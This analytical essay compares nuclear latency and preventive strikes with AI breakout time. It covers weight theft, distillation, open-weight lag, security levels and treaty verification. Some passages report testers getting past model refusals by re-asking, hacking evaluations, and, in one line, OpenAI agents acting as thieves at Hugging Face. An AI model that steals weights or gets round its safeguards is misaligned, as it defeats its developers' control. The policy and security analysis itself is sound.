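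Scholars disagree about whether a state very close to a bomb can still reassure others. In *Atomic Leverage*, Volpe (2017) studied states that used the threat of arming to win concessions from Washington, and found that the threat worked best at an intermediate level of latency. With too little latency, the threat isn't credible. Once a state can produce fissile material and turn it into a weapon, others come to see a bomb as inevitable and have no reason to offer concessions for a promise not to build one. Fuhrmann accepts that being so close to a bomb makes reassurance harder but thinks that treaties and visible restraint can still work.

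Fuhrmann returned to the theory in August 2026, after the Israeli and American attacks on Iran described below. In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (2026), he kept the same conditions and still considered Germany, the Netherlands and Japan particularly well placed to meet them. All three can make fissile material, and few if any foreign observers think they are secretly rushing to build a bomb. But they are also American allies, so it is hard to tell how much their latent capability protects them.

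### Why the statistical studies disagree

Fuhrmann and Tkach searched the public record for enrichment and reprocessing plants in 69 countries that had run at least one research reactor. They found 241 plants and counted a state as latent if it had at least one in operation and no nuclear weapons. They examined every ordered pair of countries in each year from 1945 to 2000, so Iraq as a possible challenger to Iran in 1975 is one observation and Iran as a possible challenger to Iraq is another. The outcome was whether the challenger started a militarised dispute, a category that includes threats and displays of force as well as fighting. They added latency to an existing regression model of how nuclear weapons affect conflict.

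With other variables held at their averages, latency in the target was associated with a nearly 40% lower chance of a dispute. Disputes between any given pair of countries are rare, so this might mean a fall from ten to about six per 10,000 pair-years. The result held after Fuhrmann and Tkach controlled for whether either side had an active weapons programme. They also found that latent states were 77% more likely to start disputes, but this effect was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for weapons programmes.

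Mehta and Whitlark reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017), writing that "latency invites coercion without producing deterrence." They examined a wider set of military and bargaining outcomes and found that latent states were no less likely to become targets of violent disputes and were more likely to face American sanctions. They concluded that latency would probably do Iran more economic and military harm than good, and that the 2015 nuclear deal would not strengthen Iran's ability to deter attack.

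Part of the disagreement comes from what the two pairs of researchers counted. Fuhrmann and Tkach used earlier years of a database that counts Russia's 2006 flight into Japanese airspace as a militarised dispute, while Mehta and Whitlark looked at disputes that turned violent. The results fit poorly with Fuhrmann's theory. If latency works only when the stakes are high, it should prevent serious clashes and make little difference to trivial ones, yet the evidence of deterrence came from the study that included minor disputes. However, violent disputes are much rarer, so a study of them could easily miss a real effect.

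How studies code latency also matters. *Almost nuclear* counts a country as latent if it has even one laboratory that can separate a little plutonium, and about 40% of the 241 plants were laboratories. This rule puts Yugoslavia in the same category as Japan. Older indexes based on general industry and research reactors did worse. One gave Colombia the highest possible score in 2001, though the country could not make fissile material.

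Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, counted 32 states that had been latent at some time. Five, including Canada and Spain, never had a weapons programme, 17 had one but never acquired nuclear weapons, and ten acquired them. If latency protects a country like Canada and endangers one like Iraq, the average effect across all of them could be positive, negative or close to zero, depending on which countries and years a researcher includes.

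A database of country pairs also contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. Japan's latency in 1985 and in 1986 is practically the same fact, and it is repeated in every pairing of Japan with another country. Fuhrmann and Tkach adjusted their margins of error for repeated observations of the same pair, but this does not account for the dependence between Japan's many pairs. In effect, the evidence comes from the histories of about thirty countries, several of which ended up with a nuclear arsenal.

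Finally, Whitlark and Mehta found that alliances, long-running rivalries and economic capacity make states more likely to become latent, while energy needs generally do not. Rivalries also make conflict more likely and strong allies make it less likely, so some of the apparent effect of enrichment plants may come from the reasons countries built them. Fuhrmann and Tkach acknowledged that they had found a correlation and could not establish causation.

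*Reaping Rewards* (Fuhrmann, 2024) examined what follows when a country first becomes latent, using a research design meant to identify causes. It tested the effects on fatal military disputes, international crises, other states' foreign-policy preferences and deployments of American troops. It is a chapter of Fuhrmann's book *Influence Without Arms*, which combines such tests with 20 case studies. According to NSI's *Influence Without Arms* (2025), a summary of a talk Fuhrmann gave to a US defence research programme, latent states with restrained programmes tended to benefit. For example, their adversaries were more likely to adopt policies that favoured them. States actively pursuing weapons faced entrenched opposition and the risk of preventive strikes.

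Separating restrained from unrestrained programmes is a better test than comparing all latent states with all others, and it could explain why earlier averages conflicted. But it splits an already small number of cases into two groups. It also sorts countries partly by their leaders' decisions, which researchers can often learn only afterwards and a government considering an air strike has to guess.

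### Eighteen plans to attack

Looking only at states that became targets leaves out attacks that leaders planned and then abandoned. Fuhrmann and the political scientist Sarah Kreps collected cases of both kinds from 1941 to 2000. They counted a government as having seriously considered an attack if a leader or cabinet-level official authorised force that was never used, asked another country to help, or argued privately for a strike. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* reports that their database contains 18 cases in which a country seriously considered a preventive attack on an enemy's nuclear plants, or roughly one every three years.

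Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) found that states were more likely to attack another country's nuclear programme, or to consider attacking it, when they had already fought that country, when its government was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign-policy interests. Technical progress alone was a poor predictor. The United States considered striking China's programme in the early 1960s, and the Soviet Union considered it in 1969, when China already had the bomb, but neither attacked.

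Most attacks on nuclear sites before 2000 took place during wars already under way. Allied forces sabotaged and bombed German-controlled nuclear sites during the Second World War, Iran and Iraq hit each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi sites in 1991. The main exception is Israel's attack on Iraq in 1981. The wartime attacks show that warring states will hit nuclear sites when they can, but they are weaker evidence that nuclear latency starts wars, since the wars had other causes.

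### Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Iran had already bombed it with little effect the previous September. Prime Minister Menachem Begin argued that if Israel had waited, Saddam Hussein would have had several bombs of the kind dropped on Hiroshima.

Iraq was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and inspectors visited its sites, but this did not reassure Israel. Iraq also could not credibly threaten to arm quickly, because it had no large enrichment plant and would have needed to run the reactor and then separate plutonium from the fuel. In Fuhrmann's terms, it lacked both reassurance and the means to arm quickly. Israel also avoided the danger of spreading contamination, which a later attack would have carried, by striking the reactor before it contained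 radioactive fuel.

The raid's effect on Iraq's programme is disputed. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, working with Iraqi sources, argues that Iraq had no organised weapons programme before the raid, and that the raid led it to begin a secret one, the outcome the attack was meant to prevent. Defenders of the raid reply that a working reactor might have given Iraq plutonium before its 1991 war with the United States. Nobody can be sure what would have happened without the raid, but it is well documented that a hidden programme grew after 1981, and inspectors discovered how large it was only after the 1991 war.

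Israel struck again on 6 September 2007, at al Kibar in eastern Syria. Syria had been secretly building a reactor there with North Korean help, and it was close to completion. Because Syria had built so little else, Israeli officials were confident that they needed to destroy only this site.

Syria's reactor at Al Kibar could not have deterred anyone, because Syria was hiding it. Once Israel knew about it, the secrecy itself suggested that the reactor was for weapons. After Israel bombed the site, Syria denied that it had held a reactor, cleared it and did not retaliate. Syria is not known to have tried again, whereas Iraq's programme went underground and grew after it was bombed.

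### Japan

Japan is far closer to a bomb than Iraq or Syria ever was. It can enrich uranium and owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. In 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Japan could make at least a crude weapon within a year. Other estimates run from under six months to two years.

Japan's programme is open to international inspectors, and it has not been attacked. At times Japanese signals have come close to an explicit threat. NSI's summary of Fuhrmann's talk cites a warning that Japan could quickly start producing nuclear weapons if a North Korean missile landed on its soil. China and North Korea may well take this possibility into account.

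Japan's potential attackers also have to take into account the United States, which has a treaty obligation to defend Japan and keeps tens of thousands of troops there. Either the alliance or the latency would be enough to explain why nobody has bombed a Japanese enrichment plant, so this case can't show whether latency deterred an attack. The same problem applies to Germany and the Netherlands, which are members of NATO. Japan's case does show that being months from a bomb does not by itself provoke an attack.

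Argentina and Brazil are a useful case because neither had protection like Japan's. They were longtime rivals, though they had not fought each other in modern times, and both developed enrichment programmes partly in secret. Neither attacked the other's plants. The most likely explanation is that they were less hostile to each other than Israel and Iraq were, though the mutual inspections of nuclear material they agreed to in 1991 probably helped to keep the peace once they began.

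### Iran

Iran comes closest to a real test, because it had advanced enrichment, dangerous enemies and no nuclear-armed ally pledged to defend it. In a 2025 War on the Rocks article, Fuhrmann called latent deterrence "a dangerous game" and pointed out that Iran had faced possible attack since 2002, when the world learned of its enrichment plant at Natanz.

For more than two decades nobody bombed Iran's nuclear programme. Israel and the United States relied mostly on sanctions, sabotage and diplomacy instead. Iran had put one of its enrichment plants, Fordow, about 300 feet under a mountain. Other governments came closest to seeing the programme as restrained while Iran kept to the 2015 nuclear deal, but Iran gradually abandoned the deal's limits after the United States withdrew.

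Iran's latency also did not prevent the United States from killing the general Qasem Soleimani in January 2020. Senator Lindsey Graham predicted that Iran would respond by racing for a bomb. Iran announced that it would no longer observe the 2015 nuclear deal's limits on enrichment, but it did not build a weapon.

By 13 June 2025, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for ten bombs on the earlier calculation of about 42 kg each. American intelligence officials had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not restarted the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. Israel claimed that Iran was taking steps towards a weapon and attacked on 13 June, two days before Iran and the United States were due to hold another round of talks. On 22 June American aircraft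 dropped their heaviest bunker-busting bombs on Fordow and Natanz, and missiles hit a third site at Isfahan. A ceasefire followed two days later.

Iran had the means to make fissile material, and a direct attack on its territory was a very serious threat, but it had not reassured Israel that it would not build a bomb. Although American intelligence agencies thought Iran had not decided to build one, it held a stock of 60% enriched uranium, which has little civilian use, and Israel's government would not rely on Iran's restraint. This fits both Fuhrmann's theory and Volpe's warning about having too much latency.

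The timing of Israel's 2025 attack suggests that nuclear latency was only part of the cause. Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's main ally on Israel's border, during 2024 and damaged Iran's air defences that October. This made an attack less risky in 2025 than it had been earlier, when Iran was further from a bomb. If Israel's decision had depended only on breakout time, it would have had reason to strike in 2021 or 2022.

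The attack also ran against a pattern Fuhrmann had observed, that preventive attacks tend to come before nuclear sites are operating because bombing them later could spread radioactive material. He had also observed that working enrichment plants usually make a programme harder to destroy. Israel and the United States hit plants that had been running for years, and inspectors reported no rise in radiation outside the sites. Enrichment plants contain uranium hexafluoride, which is toxic, but not the intensely radioactive fuel of a working reactor. In June 2025 the attackers left Iran's power reactor at Bushehr alone. Fuhrmann's observation about timing therefore seems to hold better for reactors than for enrichment plants.

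In July 2025 Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors, who could not verify what had become of the 60% stock. The bombing had damaged the plants, but it also made it harder for outsiders to know how close Iran still was to a bomb. In September the UN sanctions that the 2015 deal had lifted came back into force. Iran had no nuclear weapon when the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, on a much larger scale, and killed Khamenei. Fuhrmann had argued that latent deterrence is weakest against an enemy that wants to remove a government, because the war may be over before the bomb is ready.

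Eight years before that second attack, Mehta and Whitlark expected Iran's latency to bring it more harm than security. They have been right about Iran so far, though their prediction assumed a deal that has since collapsed.

### Why some states were tolerated and others attacked

The four main cases differ on several points at once, as the table shows.

| | Iraq, 1981 | Syria, 2007 | Iran, 2025 | Japan |
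|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could it make enough material for a bomb? | No, its reactor was not yet running | No, its reactor was unfinished | Yes | Yes |
| Did its enemies expect it to arm? | Israel did | Israel did | Israel did | Mostly not |
| Did a nuclear-armed ally promise to defend it? | No | No | No | Yes, the United States |
| Had it fought the attacker before? | Yes | Yes | Yes, in 2024 | Nobody attacked |
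| What happened? | One raid | One raid | Two campaigns by 2026 | No attack |

The best-supported lesson is that how close a country is to being able to build a bomb does not determine whether it is attacked. Israel bombed two countries that could not yet make bomb material, while Japan and several others have been within reach of a bomb for decades without being attacked. This agrees with Fuhrmann and Kreps's study of a much larger set of cases, which found that past fighting and opposed interests mattered a great deal. The lesson doesn't depend on knowing exactly what any leader was thinking.

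Whether reassurance prevents attack is less certain. Restrained states have mostly been left alone, but most of the obvious examples are allies of the United States or have no enemy likely to bomb them. Iran under the 2015 deal is better evidence because it had the same enemies before and after, but the limits held for only about three years.

The claim that latency deters attack is weaker still. Iran went more than twenty years without an air strike on its enrichment plants. Washington was cautious partly because it feared pushing Iran into building a bomb, but also because of Iran's missiles, its allies in Lebanon and the depth of the Fordow plant. When some of these other deterrents weakened, Iran's threat to build a bomb was not enough to prevent an attack.

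Israel carried out all three attacks in the table, and the United States joined it only against Iran. Israel is a small country that regards a hostile nuclear power in its region as a threat to its existence, and it has its own undeclared arsenal. Another state in its position might have waited or been unable to strike. Any estimate of how often latency provokes an attack therefore depends heavily on the decisions of a few Israeli governments.

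## Does breakout time still mean anything when model weights can be copied or stolen?

Iran's breakout time depended on its own uranium and centrifuges, and another country's progress could not shorten it. In AI, a company that builds a model with a dangerous capability can shorten everyone else's breakout time, because others may be able to steal its weights, train their own model on its outputs, or wait for someone to publish an equally good one. Breakout time still means something for AI, but only as the time the quickest of these routes would take, which may be days for some capabilities.

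### Uranium and model weights compared

Stealing enriched uranium leaves a gap in the owner's stock that an inspector can find, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. A model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up two terabytes. That fits on a portable drive, and a connection that carries a billion bits a second could send it in about four and a half hours. Destroying a data centre also does nothing to a copy kept elsewhere.

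Uranium enrichment and AI development may both move fastest near the end. Going from 60% to 90% enrichment is quick because most of the unwanted uranium-238 has already been removed. AI development may speed up because a better model can help build its successor, whereas enriched uranium does nothing to improve the centrifuges. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a developer whose systems progress from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. The model assumes that this takes 18 months at full speed, and that research with the same computing power becomes ten times as fast along the way. The developer needs about 15 months for the first half of the scale and three for the second. Nobody has measured such a curve, and the inputs come from a scenario. If the real curve is similar, a developer that seems halfway to a dangerous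 capability has already spent most of the time needed to reach it.

Inspectors in Iran could concentrate on a few plants whose only purpose was to enrich uranium, but the data centres that train AI models also run chatbots, online shops and hospital records. The largest data centres are easy to find because they use as much electricity as a city, but a dangerous model may not need one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that a large new training run should be visible, but that a little extra training on an existing model could give other countries hardly any warning. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt advanced AI.

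A country can also lengthen its breakout time by shipping uranium abroad. Iran did this in December 2015, when it sent about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and would have had to enrich fresh material to replace it. A company can delete a model's weights in front of inspectors, but this doesn't prove that no other copies exist. Barnett and Scher think countries might have to delete some models, but they accept that verifying deletion looks difficult. A government that kept a hidden copy could regain the capability in the time it takes to load the weights onto chips.

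### The quickest of four routes

A state or group that lacks a capability can build its own model, steal one, distil a stronger one, or wait for an open-weight model that is good enough. Its breakout time is the shortest of these:

breakout time = min(own development, theft + setting up, distillation, waiting + setting up)

The table uses invented figures for a scenario in which a foreign company has just finished a model that passes a threshold for hacking capability and will release it as a paid service in two months. A state with some chips and engineers, but no leading developer, wants the same capability.

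| Route | Steps (invented figures) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Own development | 6 months to install more chips, 18 to train and improve models | 24 months |
| Theft | 4 months to get in and copy the weights, 1 to set them up | 5 months |
| Distillation | 2 months until release, 3 collecting answers, 6 training | 11 months |
| Open-weight model | 2 months until release, 6 until an open-weight model catches up, 1 to set it up | 9 months |

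The state would need two years on its own, but its breakout time is five months because it can steal the company's model. If the company improves its security so that a break-in takes 14 months instead of four, the breakout time rises by only four months, to nine, because the state can wait for an open-weight model. If governments also stop developers from publishing such models, the state turns to distillation and needs 11 months. If the company then keeps its model internal, the state can no longer distil it and has to rely on theft, which now takes 15 months.

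Uncertainty shortens these times further. Suppose that, after the security improvement, the state has a 25% chance of stealing the model within eight months, a 40% chance of finding a good enough open-weight model by then, and a 25% chance of success by distillation. If the three chances are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.75 × 0.60 × 0.75, or 34%. The state therefore has about a two-in-three chance of getting the capability within eight months, though any single route would probably take longer. In practice the chances are linked, because a state short of chips would struggle with every route, so the true figure would be somewhat lower.

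A government seeking a nuclear weapon also has a choice of routes, such as plutonium or a hidden enrichment plant, but none of them automatically gets shorter when a foreign company improves its product.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

Once a leading company has a capability, anyone with enough chips can wait for an open-weight model to match it, which takes no skill, so their breakout time is at most the open-weight lag. AISI has measured this lag with the hacking tests already described, and so has Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported on 16 October 2026 that the best open-weight model for hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier.

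| Who measured it | What they measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | General ability | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 | Simulated attacks on whole networks | just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 | Hacking tests combined | 6 to 7 months |

Open models' lag seems longer for hacking than for general ability, and longest for sustained attacks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it got only as far as the older Claude Opus 4.5. AISI trusts the short tasks more, because it has only a few simulated networks, and it can't tell whether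 the open models stall because they lack hacking skill or because they lose track of a long plan.

AISI did little to draw out the open models' best performance, so the real gap may be a little smaller. For general ability, though, the gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models*, whose writers run a private test of their own, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn Epoch AI's four months into nearly eight. It also notes that some private tests may exaggerate the gap, because outside companies sometimes run open models badly. Its writers call their data the best they could find with medium effort, so a range of four to eight months is about as precise as the evidence allows.

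An average lag also hides jumps in capability. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the leap that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Epoch AI's hacking figure narrows the date when open-weight models are expected to match GPT-6 Astra to March or early April 2027, but that is a guess about a very unusual model based on ordinary ones.

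When the open-weight model arrives, its users will face few obstacles. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. A full-length attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either of the two Claude Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model was also less capable at the attacks.

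The lag would probably grow if the leading companies stopped. Gan divides a follower's progress into its own research and what it learns from the leader. As the gap closes there is less left to learn, so the follower slows down. If u is the ratio of learned progress to the follower's own at the moment when the leader halts, then

time to catch up = lead × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

A follower that gets about 80% of its progress from the leader (u = 3.9) needs 12 months to close a six-month gap, while one that gets half of its progress that way (u = 1) needs about eight months. Gan calculated u from an assumed lead and an assumed catch-up time rather than measuring it. Some dependence on the leader is still plausible, since open-weight developers can read what the leading companies publish and buy access to what they sell.

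### What distillation passes on

Leading AI companies have accused rivals of distilling their models without permission. In January 2025 OpenAI claimed to have evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accused, and Anthropic has campaigned for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so they have reasons to assume the worst about heavy use by a rival.

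Testing suggests that distillation copies general ability better than dangerous skill. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 and set a new record for open-weight models, but could not complete the hardest stages of turning a flaw into a working attack. The leading American models averaged 76.2% on the same test. CAISI had earlier judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

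The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's shortfall. If so, the reason is probably that a distiller can learn only from the answers it can get. Companies block many requests about hacking and usually show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, so a distiller would collect many examples of good general programming but few of good attacks. Safeguards on a released model would then offer some protection against rival developers as well as criminals, and distillation would bring a state near a hacking threshold more readily than across it.

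### Does a near-threshold model invite theft?

Someone who steals a model's weights gains only the time until a free equivalent appears. For a model already on sale, that is perhaps six months, and a thief willing to accept the safeguards can open an account instead. An unreleased model is worth more, because outsiders cannot use it legally and open-weight developers have not started to catch up. On incentives alone, a thief who wants a restricted ability gains most by stealing a model that its owner has restricted because it is close to a threshold, since most of the safeguards do not come with the weights.

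In 2024 RAND, a US research organisation, published a scale of five security levels for model weights. Each level corresponds to the kind of attacker that a company should be able to stop:

| Security level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
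| 5 | The same states' highest-priority operations |

Painter describes RAND's report as very influential on company policies. Its lower security levels roughly match ordinary practice in commercial software. Above level 3, he says, experts disagree about whether a company can keep a state out at all, or for how long. For a state that plans to steal the weights, breakout time includes however long the company can keep it out.

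Companies have claimed protection only up to the middle of this scale. When Anthropic adopted stricter security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it aimed to stop most criminal groups, but not state programmes that specifically targeted the company. Google's 2025 framework recommended roughly level 2 for models that greatly help hackers, and level 4 only for a model that could fully automate AI research. Under those standards, the defences around a critically good hacking model would not have been designed to stop a foreign intelligence service. OpenAI tightened the protection of Astra's weights in August 2026 but did not publicly commit to stopping a state.

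In 2025 Anthropic began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, a measure that deserves more attention than it got. If the two-terabyte file described above had to pass through a connection capped at ten million bits a second, the transfer would take more than 18 days, and the staff would have that long to notice it. The cap is hypothetical, but the calculation is as solid as the one for centrifuges. It applies to any attacker who has to use the network, however skilled, but not to an employee who copies the weights onto a drive.

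Many of the recorded cases involve employees or partners. In March 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres, and a US jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and took details of its technology from a staff forum but, according to the New York Times, did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

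None of these people stole the weights of a leading closed model. This is only mildly reassuring, because a competent state would try to leave no trace, and copying a file leaves the original in place. The record suggests that a company should worry at least as much about the people it gives access to as about outsiders who break in. Models are now possible thieves too, as OpenAI's agents demonstrated at Hugging Face.

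### What a thief still lacks

A thief needs chips to run a stolen model, but not many for a single copy. The Nvidia H200, a widely used chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the two-terabyte model would fit on 15 of them, or two ordinary servers. That is enough for a few carefully chosen attacks. A thief would need thousands of chips to attack thousands of companies at once or to use the model for AI research. A shortage of chips therefore limits how much harm a thief can do, but it doesn't stop the thief from gaining the capability.

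The thief also lacks the software that surrounds the model. Without good tools, a stolen model would perform well below its best, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on the standard harness for ARC-AGI-3. But training a model to decline harmful requests gives the owner little protection because, as AISI points out, anyone with the weights can often easily undo that training.

Stealing a model does not give a state the ability to make the next one. The training data, methods and staff stay with the company, and the stolen copy is soon outdated. GPT-6 Astra had a much faster successor within three months. A state that steals one model gains on its rivals once and then falls behind again, unless it can use the model to speed up its own research. That requires chips and good researchers, both of which China has.

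### Rules built on breakout time

Barnett and Scher define breakout time as the time a country would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. They discuss it in a scenario, not the one they favour, in which countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage. They argue that this arrangement is stable only if each country can detect a violation and respond before the violator breaks out. To make that possible, countries can make their projects easier to see, for instance by tracking chips now and agreeing never to put data centres in bunkers or on submarines. They can also lengthen breakout time by dismantling data centres and chip factories, much as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922. If a model could automate AI research, breakout time might be very short even with few chips, and they suggest that countries might then have to delete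 the model.

The scenario needs security that keeps criminals out while letting rival states observe each other's progress. But a foreign intelligence service that can get far enough into a company to learn how good its new model is may also be able to copy it. Formal inspections would avoid this problem better than deliberately weak security.

An essay written just before the summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026 proposes limiting AI development so that a skilled, well-funded team would still need two to three years to get from permitted models to gravely dangerous ones. It defines these as systems that can fully improve themselves or that enable attacks with biological weapons. The essay would accept a true breakout time of one year, which gives slow institutions time to react, but asks for more because the estimates are so poor. METR's time horizons for leading models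 are uncertain by a year of progress or more, so a margin of one or two years is about the right size.

The limit would also change over time. If somebody leaked a method that made training 20% more efficient, the overseers might order the strongest permitted model deleted and fall back to the one before it. If a developer published an open-weight model above the limit, the overseers would cut the number of chips that anyone may own. Under this scheme, a stronger permitted model with fewer chips could give the same breakout time as a weaker one with more.

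The author believes that AI is only one to two years from full self-improvement, and would therefore delete at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. But deletion can set everyone back only as far as the best open-weight models, which nobody can recall and which the author puts six to eight months behind. Together, these estimates give a breakout time of 18 to 32 months after the deletions, so the proposal would reach its own minimum of two years only if the more hopeful estimates were right. They also assume that rebuilding the deleted models would take as long as building them did, even though the people who know how would still be around. Deep cuts in chips would have to make up any shortfall.

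A limit that was safe when the treaty was signed would not stay safe, either. In Gan's model, two rivals pause development but keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. A follower that cheats from the first day needs 12 months to reach the paused leader. One that starts a year into the pause needs 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7, though the gap in capability has not changed. If a follower started cheating after a year, a treaty that promised detection within ten months would not guarantee catching it before it reached the leader.

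Gan's equations also show how much monitoring a treaty would need. If inspectors' findings arrive at a steady average rate of m per month, and the window for a useful response is w months, the probability that cheating goes undetected throughout the window is e^(−m·w). To keep this below 10%, inspectors would need to detect cheating within an average of 5.2 months at the start of the pause, and 2.5 months two years later. The limit falls because the number of chips grows. A treaty that froze that number would remove this cause, but better training methods would still shorten the time.

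A simpler limit would be a fixed cap on the computing used in a training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts an agreement with such a cap. It would exempt small runs, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research into more efficient methods, because otherwise developers could do more each year under the same cap. The research restrictions seem hardest to enforce, since small groups can do some of this work with little equipment.

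### AI in the "dead zone" for arms control

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that any agreement of this kind can work. Their chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) draws on their study of the main weapons technologies of the past 150 years. They asked how easily an outsider could tell military from civilian uses, and how widely each technology was used across the economy and the armed forces. If the uses look alike, a state can easily cheat, so inspectors have to look closely. If the technology is also widely used, close inspection exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement. They place technologies with both problems, including AI, in a "dead zone" for arms control.

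Governments could accept nuclear inspections because nuclear energy is separate from most other military technology, so an inspector who visits a power reactor learns very little about the country's tanks or aircraft. An inspector of an advanced AI model might have to see the algorithms, the training data and how the military uses the model. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency are fundamentally flawed.

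Their argument is stronger against a ban on military AI than against a limit based on breakout time. A rule that nobody may train a model above a certain size does not require anyone to tell a military model from a civilian one. Inspectors would instead have to tell chips that are training new models from chips that are running existing ones, which is easier. The draft agreement on superintelligence starts its chip monitoring with this distinction. It is still difficult to make, because reinforcement learning involves running a model many times and could look much like serving customers.

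Exposing secrets remains a problem under either kind of rule. A data centre's records would show how much business a company does and perhaps when the armed forces are busy. Gan's model includes the financial cost of monitoring but not the harm from revealing secrets. In its main example, rivals can sustain a pause for almost 19 months, but doubling the cost of monitoring makes an agreement impossible from the first day. If governments think exposing their secrets is as bad as paying for monitoring a second time, Vaynman and Volpe are right that exposure prevents an agreement in that example.

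History partly supports them. War on the Rocks compares missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to identify, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Governments have signed missile treaties with verification, while the convention against biological weapons still has no standing system of inspection. The nature of the technology made it hard to agree on inspections, but the talks also failed because of political disputes, including ones over export controls and defensive research.

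Vaynman and Volpe also assumed that advances in AI would stay fairly public, because companies profit from announcing them. That assumption looks less safe now that Mills has reported that Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models far stronger than the ones they sell. If governments can't see the best models, they can't calculate how far anyone is from a threshold, and they will rely on suspicion instead.

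As an alternative, they propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example by running it on separate hardware and isolated networks. They cite rockets as a precedent. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union based their long-range missiles and their space launchers in much the same way. Later they put the missiles in remote underground silos and kept the launchers above ground, so anyone with a satellite could tell them apart. Such markings might make it easier to limit AI in weapons, but they would not show how close a company is to a dangerous capability, and a commercial model that is good at hacking would not carry one.

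### Computing power as the nearest thing to fissile material

Chips are the one ingredient of AI that resembles uranium. A chip is in one place at a time, inspectors can count it, and a government can seize it or send it abroad. The supply is even easier to control than that of centrifuges, because one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Quantity also matters, as it does for enrichment. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

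For an actor that has to train its own model, the calculation looks very much like the one for uranium:

training time = operations needed ÷ (chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved)

This example uses a model that needs 10^26 operations to train, the figure at which California's law begins to apply, and chips that each do 10^15 operations a second at 40% efficiency. In the last column, better methods reduce the operations needed to a third of that number.

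| Chips available | Training time now | Training time a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 days | 96 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 10 days |

An actor without chips must also build a data centre to house them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's finding that the fastest planned data centre of one gigawatt, a size suited to the largest training runs, will take 12 months to build, and that the fastest large site so far took about four. The paper uses such figures to discuss how much notice a country should have to give before leaving a treaty, so that the others have time to stay ahead. Notice of less than four months would clearly be too short, and countries that already own data centres could move much faster.

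The comparison between AI chips and enriched uranium has limits that would quickly come up in negotiations. The 2015 deal could cap Iran's stock of enriched uranium at 300 kg because Iran needed very little of it. Businesses around the world need millions of AI chips every day, and a company can switch them from serving customers to training a model without moving anything. The compute needed to train a model to a given capability falls by two-thirds a year, while the amount of uranium-235 needed for a bomb does not. Inspectors also could not judge the capability of a state by counting chips if it already had the weights and needed only 15 chips to run the model.

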